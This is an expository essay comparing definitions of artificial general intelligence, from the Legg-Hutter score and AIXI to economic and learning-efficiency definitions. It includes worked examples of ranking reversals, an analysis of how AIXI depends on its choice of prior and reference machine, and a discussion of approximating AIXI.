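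| | Ideal agent and Legg-Hutter score | Practical definitions | Efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A scale, with AIXI as its limit | Usually a threshold, sometimes a series of levels | Usually a scale, to which ARC Prize and Bennett add a human threshold |
| Tasks that count | All computable environments | Paid work or cognitive tests | Tasks people can learn (Chollet) or a class the designer names (Russell) |
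| Weight of each task | Halves with each extra bit of complexity | Pay, equal shares, or unstated | Left to whoever applies the definition |
| Comparison with humans | None | Almost always | Yes for Chollet, no for Wang and Russell |
| Learning or finished skill | Total reward, including reward earned while learning | Mostly finished skill | Learning, though Russell counts only results |
| Time and computation | Free | Rarely stated | Limited for Wang and Russell, free for Chollet |
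| Objective | Reward for the score; one fixed objective for the ideal agent | None needed, since people assign the tasks | None needed, except for Bennett, who thinks a body implies goals |

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, fits most of these differences into a single formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

score of agent A = average, over tasks drawn from D, of A's performance within budget B

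D is the task mix, or the probability of each task coming up. B is the budget, which limits computation, memory, examples, time and tool use. The Legg-Hutter score is roughly the case where simpler tasks are more likely and the budget is unlimited. In the OpenAI Charter's definition, D weights each task by its share of economic value, and the system has to beat people on tasks that make up most of that value.

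Majumdar concludes that "this system is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, their weights and the budget. In the proof, an agent does better at one task than at another, and the pass mark lies between its two results. The agent passes if all the weight is on the better task and fails if all the weight is on the worse one.

### Four systems

The Charter's definition doesn't rule out a trained model whose weights no longer change, because it concerns work and not how the system became able to do it. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, such a model could score at most 90% if it stored nothing between conversations. The Legg-Hutter score doesn't penalise fixed weights as such, because a policy is a fixed rule anyway, and AIXI's own formula never changes. It matters instead whether the agent's actions can depend on its earlier observations. A frozen model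 can use anything still in its working memory, so it can learn the rules of a puzzle game while playing it, but it fails when it needs something it no longer holds. If an environment shows a password in cycle 1 and asks for it in cycle one million, the model will probably earn no reward.

No program can match AIXI exactly, but suppose one came extremely close and needed a billion years for each action. Its Legg-Hutter score would be almost the highest possible, because the score counts cycles instead of seconds and the environment waits for each action. Chollet's formula has no term for computing time either. But the program would fail every practical definition because it could never do a day's work, and it would fail Wang's and Russell's definitions because it couldn't meet a deadline.

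A system that does most office work but learns little gets nearly the opposite results. Suppose it outperforms people at 80% of office work, measured by pay, and does no physical work. If office work accounts for 70% of all pay, the system outperforms people at 56% of paid work, which meets the Charter's threshold if "most" means more than half. If office work accounts for 60%, the system's share is 48% and it falls short. Morris and colleagues would not call it general in either case, because they require a general system to learn new skills. Its Legg-Hutter score is probably low, like Deep Blue's, because it does poorly in most simple environments.

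A useful check on definitions that mention humans is whether a median human would meet them. Apart from not being artificial, such a person meets the threshold in *From AGI to ASI*, which is set at the median human's ability. That report equates its threshold with "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI*, but a median human would not qualify as "Competent" because that level is set by the median *skilled* adult. No one who has ever lived would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which requires matching a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives another common wording, a machine that does most professions at least as well as "a typical human". The median human easily passes if that means a typical member of the public, but fails if it means a typical member of each profession.

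The human standard also changes over time. *From AGI to ASI* notes that people become more capable with better technology and education, and that in the extreme case they could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and then asking it. The paper avoids this problem by defining AGI relative to people today.

### A ranking that reverses

The choice of definition can also change which of two systems counts as more intelligent. In this invented example, each group of tasks counts as one environment, and the complexities are far smaller than those of real jobs.

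| Task group | Complexity (K) | Weight 2^(−K) | Share of wages | Agent L's result | Agent W's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple games | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bookkeeping | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Scheduling | 12 bits | 0.00024 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

L leads W by 0.113 to 0.064 when their results are weighted by simplicity, as in the Legg-Hutter score, but W leads by 0.885 to 0.24 when the same results are weighted by wages.

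L's lead comes almost entirely from the games, which carry 99% of the simplicity weight. Even if W were perfect at bookkeeping and scheduling, its score would rise only from 0.0635 to 0.0637. A compromise would be to keep every task but give extra weight to those that people care about, as the DeepMind report suggests. If the simplicity weights and wage weights are each scaled to add up to 1 and then mixed, W takes the lead once the wage weights make up more than about 38% of the mixture. The mathematics doesn't determine how much weight wages should get.

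Refusing to choose weights doesn't help much. Majumdar proves that the only average an agent is guaranteed under every possible task mix is its result on its worst task. That result is 0.2 for L and 0.3 for W, and adding a task the agent fails completely lowers it to zero.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task mix can make a system lose its AGI status, but the proof shows something weaker. If the definition allows a system to fail on 5% of tasks and it currently fails on none, the change must move more than 5% of the weight onto tasks it can't do. A system close to the limit can lose its status through a much smaller change.

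His own definition of AGI has nine conditions. One requires that access to tools improve the agent's average performance, and another requires that practice on earlier tasks improve it. An agent that performed perfectly from the start without tools could not improve, so it would fail both conditions and, oddly, not count as AGI.

### Why neither implies the other

The office system shows that a machine can meet a practical definition without coming close to the ideal. The billion-year program comes close to the ideal but fails the practical definition, though its slowness may seem to be the only reason it fails.

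Another reason, besides speed, is that a near-ideal Legg-Hutter score guarantees almost nothing about any particular job that takes many bits to describe, as nearly all real jobs do. An agent that fails completely in one environment loses at most that environment's weight from its score. A job that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1,000), or about 1 in 10^301, so a fast agent could fail at a thousand such jobs and still be within about 10^(−298) of the highest possible score.

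An ideal agent may also have an objective unrelated to bookkeeping, in which case it has no reason to do anyone's accounts unless doing so helps with that objective. Practical definitions depend on the work a system does when asked, so they partly measure whether it does what people want.

Progress by one standard may still be evidence of progress by the other. A system that quickly learns unfamiliar games will probably learn some unfamiliar jobs quickly too. But the definitions don't guarantee this link, so evidence for it has to come from experience with actual systems.

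### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues dispute the assumption, shared by most practical definitions, that human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people overlook how many tasks fall outside that range. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player in history, yet ordinary computer programs play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues consider humans bad at chess, and Carlsen good only compared with other humans.

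Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

That is true, but it doesn't show much about humans in particular. Even if a problem consists only of answering yes or no to each possible ten-bit input, there are 2^1,024 problems, or about 10^308. No physical machine could store the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. Nor would anyone want it to, since almost all of these problems have no pattern and can only be described by listing their answers. Counting every problem equally is also a choice of weights, and it makes every possible agent look narrow.

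Their case against the Legg-Hutter definition has a similar weakness. They call it infeasible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which all learning algorithms do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. Suppose a learner has seen 0, 1, 0 and must guess the next bit. Half of the possible sequences that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so if all are equally likely, no rule beats tossing a coin. But the Legg-Hutter score gives more weight to simple environments, so a learner that expects simple patterns has an advantage.

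They add that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. This would be a problem if tasks had nothing in common, but someone who has learned to add doesn't have to learn again for each new sum. They are right that no real system can do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

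*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) begins from the opposite premise, that human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone can study. It tries to list the properties that every general intelligence must have, leaving out those that humans merely happen to have. The two kinds of property are very hard to tell apart with only one example. A second example would help, but people would first have to agree that it was generally intelligent.

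### Adaptability as a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI, instead of AGI. An SAI can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. Since the list of possible skills is endless, they think testing skills one at a time is hopeless.

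This proposal deals well with economic change, because a system that learns quickly can keep up with it and a system with fixed skills can't. But taken literally, the proposal is stricter than most definitions of AGI, because no machine can learn to get better results at noughts and crosses than the many adults who never lose. Goldfeder and colleagues also say they leave it to other work to define which tasks are useful. In the example above, whether L or W was better depended entirely on that choice.

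Learning speed is also hard to measure. Chen objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, and that most things worth learning have no definite endpoint. Suppose one learner reaches 60% on a test after 10 hours and 70% after 100, while another reaches 40% and 90% at the same points. The first is ahead after 10 hours and the second after 100, so which one counts as faster depends on when they are tested. Measuring the time to a fixed score doesn't resolve this, since the first learner reaches 60% sooner but may never reach 90%.

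The rest of their case is about specialisation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, did so well because its designers built it for that task. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that one system could both predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialised systems. They allow an exception for a system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. This is a large concession, because such a system could meet the Charter's definition.

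*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also puts adaptation first but keeps the term AGI for a later stage. It argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature under any definition, because the intermediate abilities AGI would depend on are not yet in place. This is advice about the order of research, so someone could accept it and still think AGI is a good name for the final goal.

### Values in the choice of a definition

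Other critics think the disagreement over AGI is partly political. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates something. Health is another example. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good or desirable, so people with different values will disagree about which behaviour counts as intelligent.

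They find such choices throughout the definitions of AGI. The Charter counts only economically valuable work. *Levels of AGI* excludes physical tasks, although these are no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", by contrast, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee. Most definitions judge a single system, although people solve many problems in groups.

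The ideal agent also involves a choice of this kind. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a means of reaching goals, whatever the goals are. By that standard, an agent that only makes paper clips can be as intelligent as one that cures diseases. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Developers who took that view might build machines that could object to their instructions, and some people would not want that.

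A definition meant to give people a common language isn't necessarily neutral. Morris and colleagues say they want one for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but a definition that suits one of these purposes may not suit the others. They also reject Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, partly because aiming for it might be dangerous. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that avoiding such risks is therefore one of the Morris framework's aims, although its introduction doesn't list it.

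These are good reasons to distrust anyone who presents a definition of AGI as a purely technical discovery, but some claims about AGI are still matters of fact. Where to set a poverty line is a political decision, but once a government has set it, we can count the households below it. Similarly, whether wages should decide the weights is a question of values, but once the weights are set that way, we can calculate W's lead over L.

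Some of the same critics go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025). They argue that focusing on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion of consensus. They recommend stating goals more specifically, pursuing several worthwhile ones at once, and including more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

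### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, tests how useful definitions would be for a public ruling on whether AGI had arrived. It rates five types of definition as high, partial or low on each of five criteria.

| Definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Clear about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
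|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The first definition is a composite of common phrases, and it does badly mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the humans the system is compared with. The Charter mentions autonomy but gives no condition that anyone could check. Chollet's approach gets only a partial mark for stability because scores on the first and second versions of ARC-AGI are not comparable. A separate review, without marks, records who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it and who can change the rules.

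Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The first definition can support the claim if everyone accepts the chosen tasks. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also uses a well-educated adult as the standard but requires the full range of abilities, and the models failed on long-term memory. The claim also failed under *Levels of AGI* and Chollet's approach, and it could not be judged under the Charter's definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

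These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The verdict under Chollet's approach was based on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made out of date. The marks also need checking, because one person selected the definitions, wrote the criteria and did the grading, and according to the paper, nobody has tested whether a second grader would agree.

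The paper doesn't grade the Legg-Hutter score. Under the paper's rules, the score would rate well on breadth, because it counts all computable environments and no one can drop any after seeing the results. It would rate poorly as a test, because it has no pass mark and nobody can calculate it exactly. Those are weaknesses in a definition meant to decide whether AGI has arrived, but Legg and Hutter weren't trying to write that kind of definition.

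### Whether a vague term can still set a goal

The philosopher Shannon Vallor of the University of Edinburgh compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. She considers general intelligence an outdated scientific idea that refers to nothing real. The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts much of this view. Computer scientists can already describe a machine by its memory, speed, algorithms and data quality, without adding a quantity called general intelligence.

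But the post argues that AGI still makes sense as a type of product, like "word processor". Processing words is not one ability, and machines still can't do all of it, but people know what a word processor is. Word processors changed office work without taking over everything secretaries did. AGI could likewise name a machine that handles enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people.

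This is a good defence of AGI as a research goal. Engineers could work towards a useful word processor without first agreeing on what share of a secretary's job it had to do. Aguilera Briones makes the compatible point that a term meant only to help people coordinate can be vaguer than one used to decide whether AGI has arrived. The defence doesn't extend to contracts, regulations or announcements that AGI is here, which need details that a shared goal can leave open.

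Goldfeder and colleagues consider the objection that their complaint is only about words and that AGI could guide research even if "general" is the wrong name. They answer that words matter a great deal when they define a field's aim, because the belief that humans are general leads researchers to imitate humans when they could aim for more. Their worry about imitation is reasonable, but their argument is less convincing as a case against vague goals, because SAI, the guiding goal they propose instead, leaves open which tasks are useful enough to count.

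## Does the ideal rest on an arbitrary choice of prior?

AIXI is optimal relative to the universal prior. If many other priors are also reasonable, AIXI is only one of many ideal agents, and a definition of intelligence that ranks AIXI highest is no more objective than the choice of prior. In the two-lever example, a slightly lower prior probability was enough to stop the agent from exploring.

The universal prior depends on a reference machine, in effect the programming language in which program lengths are counted. Someone has to pick that machine, and critics argue that this choice can change everything. Hutter and his co-authors have sometimes written as if the choice of prior were nearly settled. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI "nearly parameter-free", and *From AGI to ASI* describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice", because it has a justification from first principles.

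### Program lengths on two machines

The standard defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. If an interpreter for machine V takes c bits on machine U, then every program for V also works on U with the interpreter in front of it. So for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U and K_V are the Kolmogorov complexities on the two machines. The constant c depends on the machines but not on x. The same holds in the other direction, with a constant of its own.

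*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) applies a matching condition to probabilities, calling a machine optimal if it gives every output at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any other given machine gives it. Being able to produce every output isn't enough, because a machine that just copies its input can do that while giving patterned strings no more probability than random ones.

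The constant can matter a lot because it is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the constant is 100 bits, changing the machine can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. One hypothesis can also gain weight while another loses it, so if the constant is 100 bits in both directions, the odds between them can change by a factor of up to about 10^60.

A predictor can recover from a prior that favors the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis starts 100 bits behind a rival, and each observation is twice as likely under the true one. After 100 observations the two are level, and after 110 the true one leads by about a thousand to one. For a sequence without randomness, starting an extra 100 bits behind adds at most 100 to the limit on the number of mistakes the predictor can make. That is negligible over a billion predictions, but the limit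 guarantees nothing if there are only 50.

An agent may not recover from a bad prior, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it wrongly expects a lever to be worthless, it doesn't pull the lever and so doesn't learn what the lever is worth. A predictor can correct its mistakes because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, such as a 1 when it expected a 0.

### An agent too frightened to explore

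In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved a series of theorems about this difference, which they describe as "entirely negative". The best-known result concerns what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than some small amount of reward.

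The proof adds one environment to an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The new environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever departs from it, ν pays zero forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. They then define a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε (epsilon) is a small number, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The resulting prior is still universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

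Suppose the policy is "always pull the familiar lever" and ε is 0.1. The weights of ν and ξ are then 0.5 and 0.05, so the agent considers ν ten times as likely as ξ. While the agent keeps pulling the familiar lever, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule never changes this ratio. The agent continues to assign probability 10/11 to getting nothing if it tries the new lever, and 1/11 to getting at most 1 per pull. It therefore values the new lever at no more than 0.091, compared with about 0.55 for the familiar one. The agent never tries the new lever, even if it would have given a reward every time.

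This agent updates correctly and maximises expected reward. Leike and Hutter point out that it also learns to predict the results of its own actions accurately, but not the results of actions it doesn't take. In another of their examples, AIXI earns a reward for every bit it predicts correctly. With a suitable dogmatic prior, it gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than it would do by tossing a coin.

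*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem without adding an environment built from the whole mixture, a step that might look like a trick. Instead, each environment gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows the policy and punishes any departure from it. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original.

The theorem depends on lasting punishments. Leike and Hutter note that an agent eventually acts as well as possible if it plans further and further ahead and considers only environments of a standard type in which no mistake is permanent. But AIXI considers all computable environments, including some in which mistakes can be permanent.

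A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every action look equally good. It applies to an agent with two possible actions and a fixed lifetime, for example 1,000 cycles. The reference machine reads the first 1,000 bits of each program as a secret key and swaps the two actions in every cycle where the key has a 1. Since all keys are equally likely, both actions lead to the same expected results, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has cycles. The result also no longer holds if the agent lives longer. The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem because it doesn't need such long programs.

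### What happens to the Legg-Hutter score

The Legg-Hutter score uses the same weights, so it depends on the machine too. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score almost as low as any agent can if it gets a dogmatic prior while the score keeps its original machine. The same can happen if the score changes machines while AIXI keeps its original prior. For the second result, they construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment gets 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

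For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is also a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. This weakens the best evidence for the score, which was that it ranked random action below simple learning, and simple learning below planning. That order holds if the reference machine resembles an ordinary programming language, but the definition doesn't require it to.

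AIXI's Pareto optimality doesn't help, because Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose that for some policy A, however bad, another policy B does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. One can construct an environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. A does better than B in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

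Pareto optimality is a stronger property in pure prediction. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that, on some measures of error, any predictor that does at least as well as the universal mixture in every environment must be identical to it. Predictions don't change what comes next, so no environment can give one predictor an easier sequence than another. But Pareto optimality still doesn't determine the mixture's weights, because giving a hypothesis more weight improves predictions where it is true, probably at the expense of predictions elsewhere.

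### Exploration that ends too early

Avoiding a rigged prior solves only part of the problem. In papers from 2010 and 2013, which Leike and Hutter cite, Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not eventually act as well as possible in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter attribute this failure to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones must start using what it knows before it has explored enough, so its initial errors may remain.

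The same effect appears in the two-lever example. Suppose the agent can pull forever, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per pull, and starts out thinking the new lever is equally likely to be good (giving a reward with probability 0.8) or bad (probability 0.2). It tries the new lever first. If it ever sees two more failures than successes, its probability that the lever is good falls to 1/17. The expected loss from another pull then exceeds the expected gain, even if that pull would reveal for certain whether the lever is good. The agent returns to the familiar lever, which gives it no information about the new one, so it never tries the new one again. If the new lever is good, the agent abandons it in this way with probability 1/16.

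The agent hasn't made a mistake by its own standard. It accepted a small chance of missing the better lever because finding out for certain would have meant giving up too much expected reward. But "optimal" here means something weaker than most readers would expect, since an optimal agent can still miss the better lever.

Leike and Hutter go through the guarantees that theorists have proposed, and find only one that is neither trivial, impossible nor dependent on the machine:

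| Guarantee | What it requires | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | No agent does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy has it |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | The best average over environments | Depends on the reference machine |
| Self-optimising | Eventually doing as well as an agent that knew the environment | Does not apply to the class of all computable environments |
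| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap to the best possible value shrinks to zero | Impossible |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average gap over time shrinks to zero | AIXI does not have it, but an agent that explores more does |

They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, but they still think it may serve as a gold standard for AI. The two views are consistent as long as one specifies the machine.

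### Attempts to repair the prior

The obvious reply is to exclude strange machines. Nobody would choose a language with a built-in threat of hell, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But "natural" is hard to define. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by supposing that machines simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely. The long-run share of time spent on each machine was meant to measure how natural it was, but the process has no stable distribution, so the method gives no answer.

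Another suggestion is to accept a machine only if it and an agreed machine can each interpret the other with a short program. Someone still has to pick the agreed machine, and the test doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic machine. By Leike and Hutter's formula, with ε at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only a four-bit interpreter to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe the chosen policy, which takes very few bits if the policy is "always pull the familiar lever". A small constant in the invariance theorem therefore doesn't protect the agent, because one harmful hypothesis gains enough weight to control it even though the ordinary hypotheses lose only a few bits.

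DeepMind's researchers have moved towards learning the prior from data. *From AGI to ASI* says that theorists often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but grants that it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. The report suggests collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on all of it. This would probably remove many absurd priors, because a system that has read about thousands of people trying new things has some reason to doubt that novelty leads to hell. But people would still choose which sources are interesting. The report also notes that watching others isn't always enough to learn to make decisions. Even if other people have pulled the lever safely, it could still be dangerous for this agent.

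The report's suggestion to give favoured tasks more weight also amounts to choosing a machine on which the relevant environments have short descriptions.

Another fix is to change how the agent acts. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds extra exploration to a Bayesian agent and achieves weak asymptotic optimality on any reference machine. Thompson sampling, a common method in practical learning systems, picks one hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability and acts for a while as if it were true. At a probability of 1/17, the agent would still try the new lever about once in 17 choices, so it would always try a good lever again.

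Leike and Hutter point out that, to explore enough, BayesExp must sometimes take actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also achieve weak asymptotic optimality by falling into a pit with no exit and no rewards. No action in the pit would get it more reward, so the gap between its value and the best possible value is zero from then on. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard of optimality would be.

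### Are simple worlds more likely?

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, they could still ask why short programs deserve more weight. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome Legg and Hutter's attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments, but reject their appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely. They argue that science finds both simplicity and complexity, from particles and galaxies to people and nations. They accept that simplicity can be a useful property of an algorithm, and cite a defence of Occam's razor in machine learning that doesn't assume the truth is simple.

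Dominitz and Manski also call simplicity a vague word that people interpret very differently. Kolmogorov complexity defines it exactly once a machine is chosen, so the remaining problem is which machine to choose. They also object that Occam's razor makes scientists settle on one hypothesis when several fit the evidence. This objection doesn't apply to the universal prior, which keeps all the hypotheses that fit.

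Their main objection is harder to answer, though some preference for short programs is unavoidable. There are only finitely many programs below any given length, and the probabilities of all programs can't add up to more than 1. Any prior over all programs must therefore give very little total weight to those beyond some length. But this doesn't require the weight to halve with each additional bit, or a 10-bit program to get more weight than a 20-bit one.

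Dominitz and Manski add that an agent can make reasonable decisions without any prior. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst case. The minimax-regret rule picks the action with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best available choice. Suppose one pull remains and the familiar lever pays with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55. Maximin picks the familiar lever, because the new one might pay with probability only 0.2. Minimax regret picks the new lever, because its probability of paying can fall short of the best choice's by at most 0.25, while the familiar lever's can fall short by 0.35. A Bayesian needs a prior, and picks the new lever if its probability of being good is above about 0.42. Decision theory doesn't rank these rules by intelligence.

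These alternatives don't yield a better universal score. Over all computable environments, every agent's worst case is one that always gives zero reward, so maximin gives every agent the same score. Regret is barely more useful, because for any agent that doesn't act at random, some environment makes its first action fatal and every other action perfect. Both rules need a shorter list of possible environments. Dominitz and Manski think that drawing up a realistic list takes intelligence, but they admit that "realistic" is also vague.

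Their work on missing data shows when a prior keeps mattering however much data is collected. Suppose 60% of the people in a poll answer, and half of those say yes. The true share of yeses lies anywhere between 30% and 70%, depending on what the other 40% would have said, and calling ten times as many people at the same response rate doesn't narrow the range. A Bayesian can get a single figure by adopting a prior about the missing 40%, but the precision then comes from the prior. Similarly, an agent that never pulls the new lever gets no data on what it does, so its beliefs about the lever continue to depend on its prior.

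A preference for simplicity can even affect how an agent treats others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that consider themselves part of the world they predict. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two different agents, so the universal prior makes each agent expect others to act somewhat as it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Such an agent can cooperate with an exact copy of itself because it expects the copy to make the same choice. A prior without the preference for simplicity might not give it the same expectations about other agents.

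### The falling apple

A claim by Yudkowsky is a good test of how much the prior contributes. In *That Alien Message*, he wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. The theory would perhaps rank below Newtonian mechanics, but would still be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that the agent might guess it from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

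A computational physicist responded to this claim in a 2023 forum post, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The physicist takes the claim to mean that the agent would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and could give general relativity a fairly high probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass. According to the post, the frames can't support either conclusion.

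In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly moving closer. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons. The post then miscalculates the acceleration, making it ten times too small. At the correct acceleration, each apple would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and in empty space they would take about 30 hours to collide. No webcam could detect this movement, and the post estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the attraction. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in a laboratory, but he needed a purpose-built balance, a 160 kg ball and an enclosure to keep out air currents.

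The frames show that the apple accelerates downwards, but the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, the agent has to suppose an object outside the picture about 10^25 times as massive as anything in it. To find that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it would have to compare the pull at different distances, but the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

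The post then reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs that include neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An agent that inferred general relativity from them would be wrong about the world they show. Some commenters replied that the pictures still had makers, who must live in a universe that permits intelligent life, so the agent could reason about that universe instead. This is possible in principle, but the agent would be relying on much more than the motion of an apple.

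Other defenders argued that shadows, water drops and the colour of the light elsewhere in the image might lead to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. The physicist answered that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which is far too little to reconstruct a spectrum. One commenter estimated that the basic laws of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while an image holds megabytes. Another objected that the agent must also describe how those laws produce these particular pixels, including the camera, the planet and the apple, and that this takes far more bits than the laws themselves. AIXI might then prefer more complicated laws with a simpler connection to the picture.

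Newton's theory and general relativity predict falls so similar that a webcam couldn't measure the difference, so the video can't favour Newton's theory and any preference for it has to come from the prior. In the best defence, one commenter argued that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved space, and that Newton's looks simpler to us partly because we take flat space for granted. The physicist found this hard to believe, and noted that for a falling apple a constant downward force is simpler than either theory.

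This disagreement is about the choice of reference machine. A program for Einstein's equations is short on a machine with curved geometry built in, but on a machine that has only flat space, the program must first define curvature. The question of what the ideal agent would think of by the third frame therefore has no definite answer until someone chooses a machine. The same commenter declined to defend the three-frame claim and conceded that it might be an overstatement.

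An agent can also have a hypothesis without having evidence for it. With the universal prior, its hypotheses include general relativity, in some computable form, before it sees any frames. Yudkowsky's claim is true in that sense but uninformative, because the agent's hypotheses also include every computable rival. If "under direct consideration" means that the theory stands out from its rivals, that must be because of the prior, since the frames don't distinguish it from Newton's theory. Yudkowsky accepts in his essay that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

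Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to encode than Newton's theory on the chosen machine. Its odds against Newton's theory are about 1 to 10^30 before the agent sees the first frame of the webcam video of an apple, and practically the same after the third frame or a million more such videos. On a machine where general relativity takes 100 fewer bits, the odds are reversed and stay reversed. To change them, the agent needs an observation on which the theories disagree, such as the 1.75 arcseconds by which the Sun bends passing starlight.

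## Can a real machine approach the ideal?

No computer can work out exactly what AIXI would do, even when the reference machine, the horizon and the rewards are fixed. Researchers have tried to approximate it by considering fewer programs, and more recently by training neural networks to predict as the universal mixture would. Faster hardware helps with both approaches, but some differences between AIXI and a real agent would remain however fast the computer was.

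### Why AIXI is incomputable

AIXI's formula adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the agent's history. To find out whether a program belongs in the sum, one has to run it. A program might print the first half of the history correctly and then stop printing. It may print the rest later, or it may run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine which will happen (the halting problem), so no program can calculate the sum exactly.

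A program can still get closer to the ideal. It can run every program of up to 10 bits for 10 steps, then every program of up to 20 bits for 20 steps, and so on. The weight it has found never falls and approaches the true total. But nobody can tell at any point how much weight is still missing.

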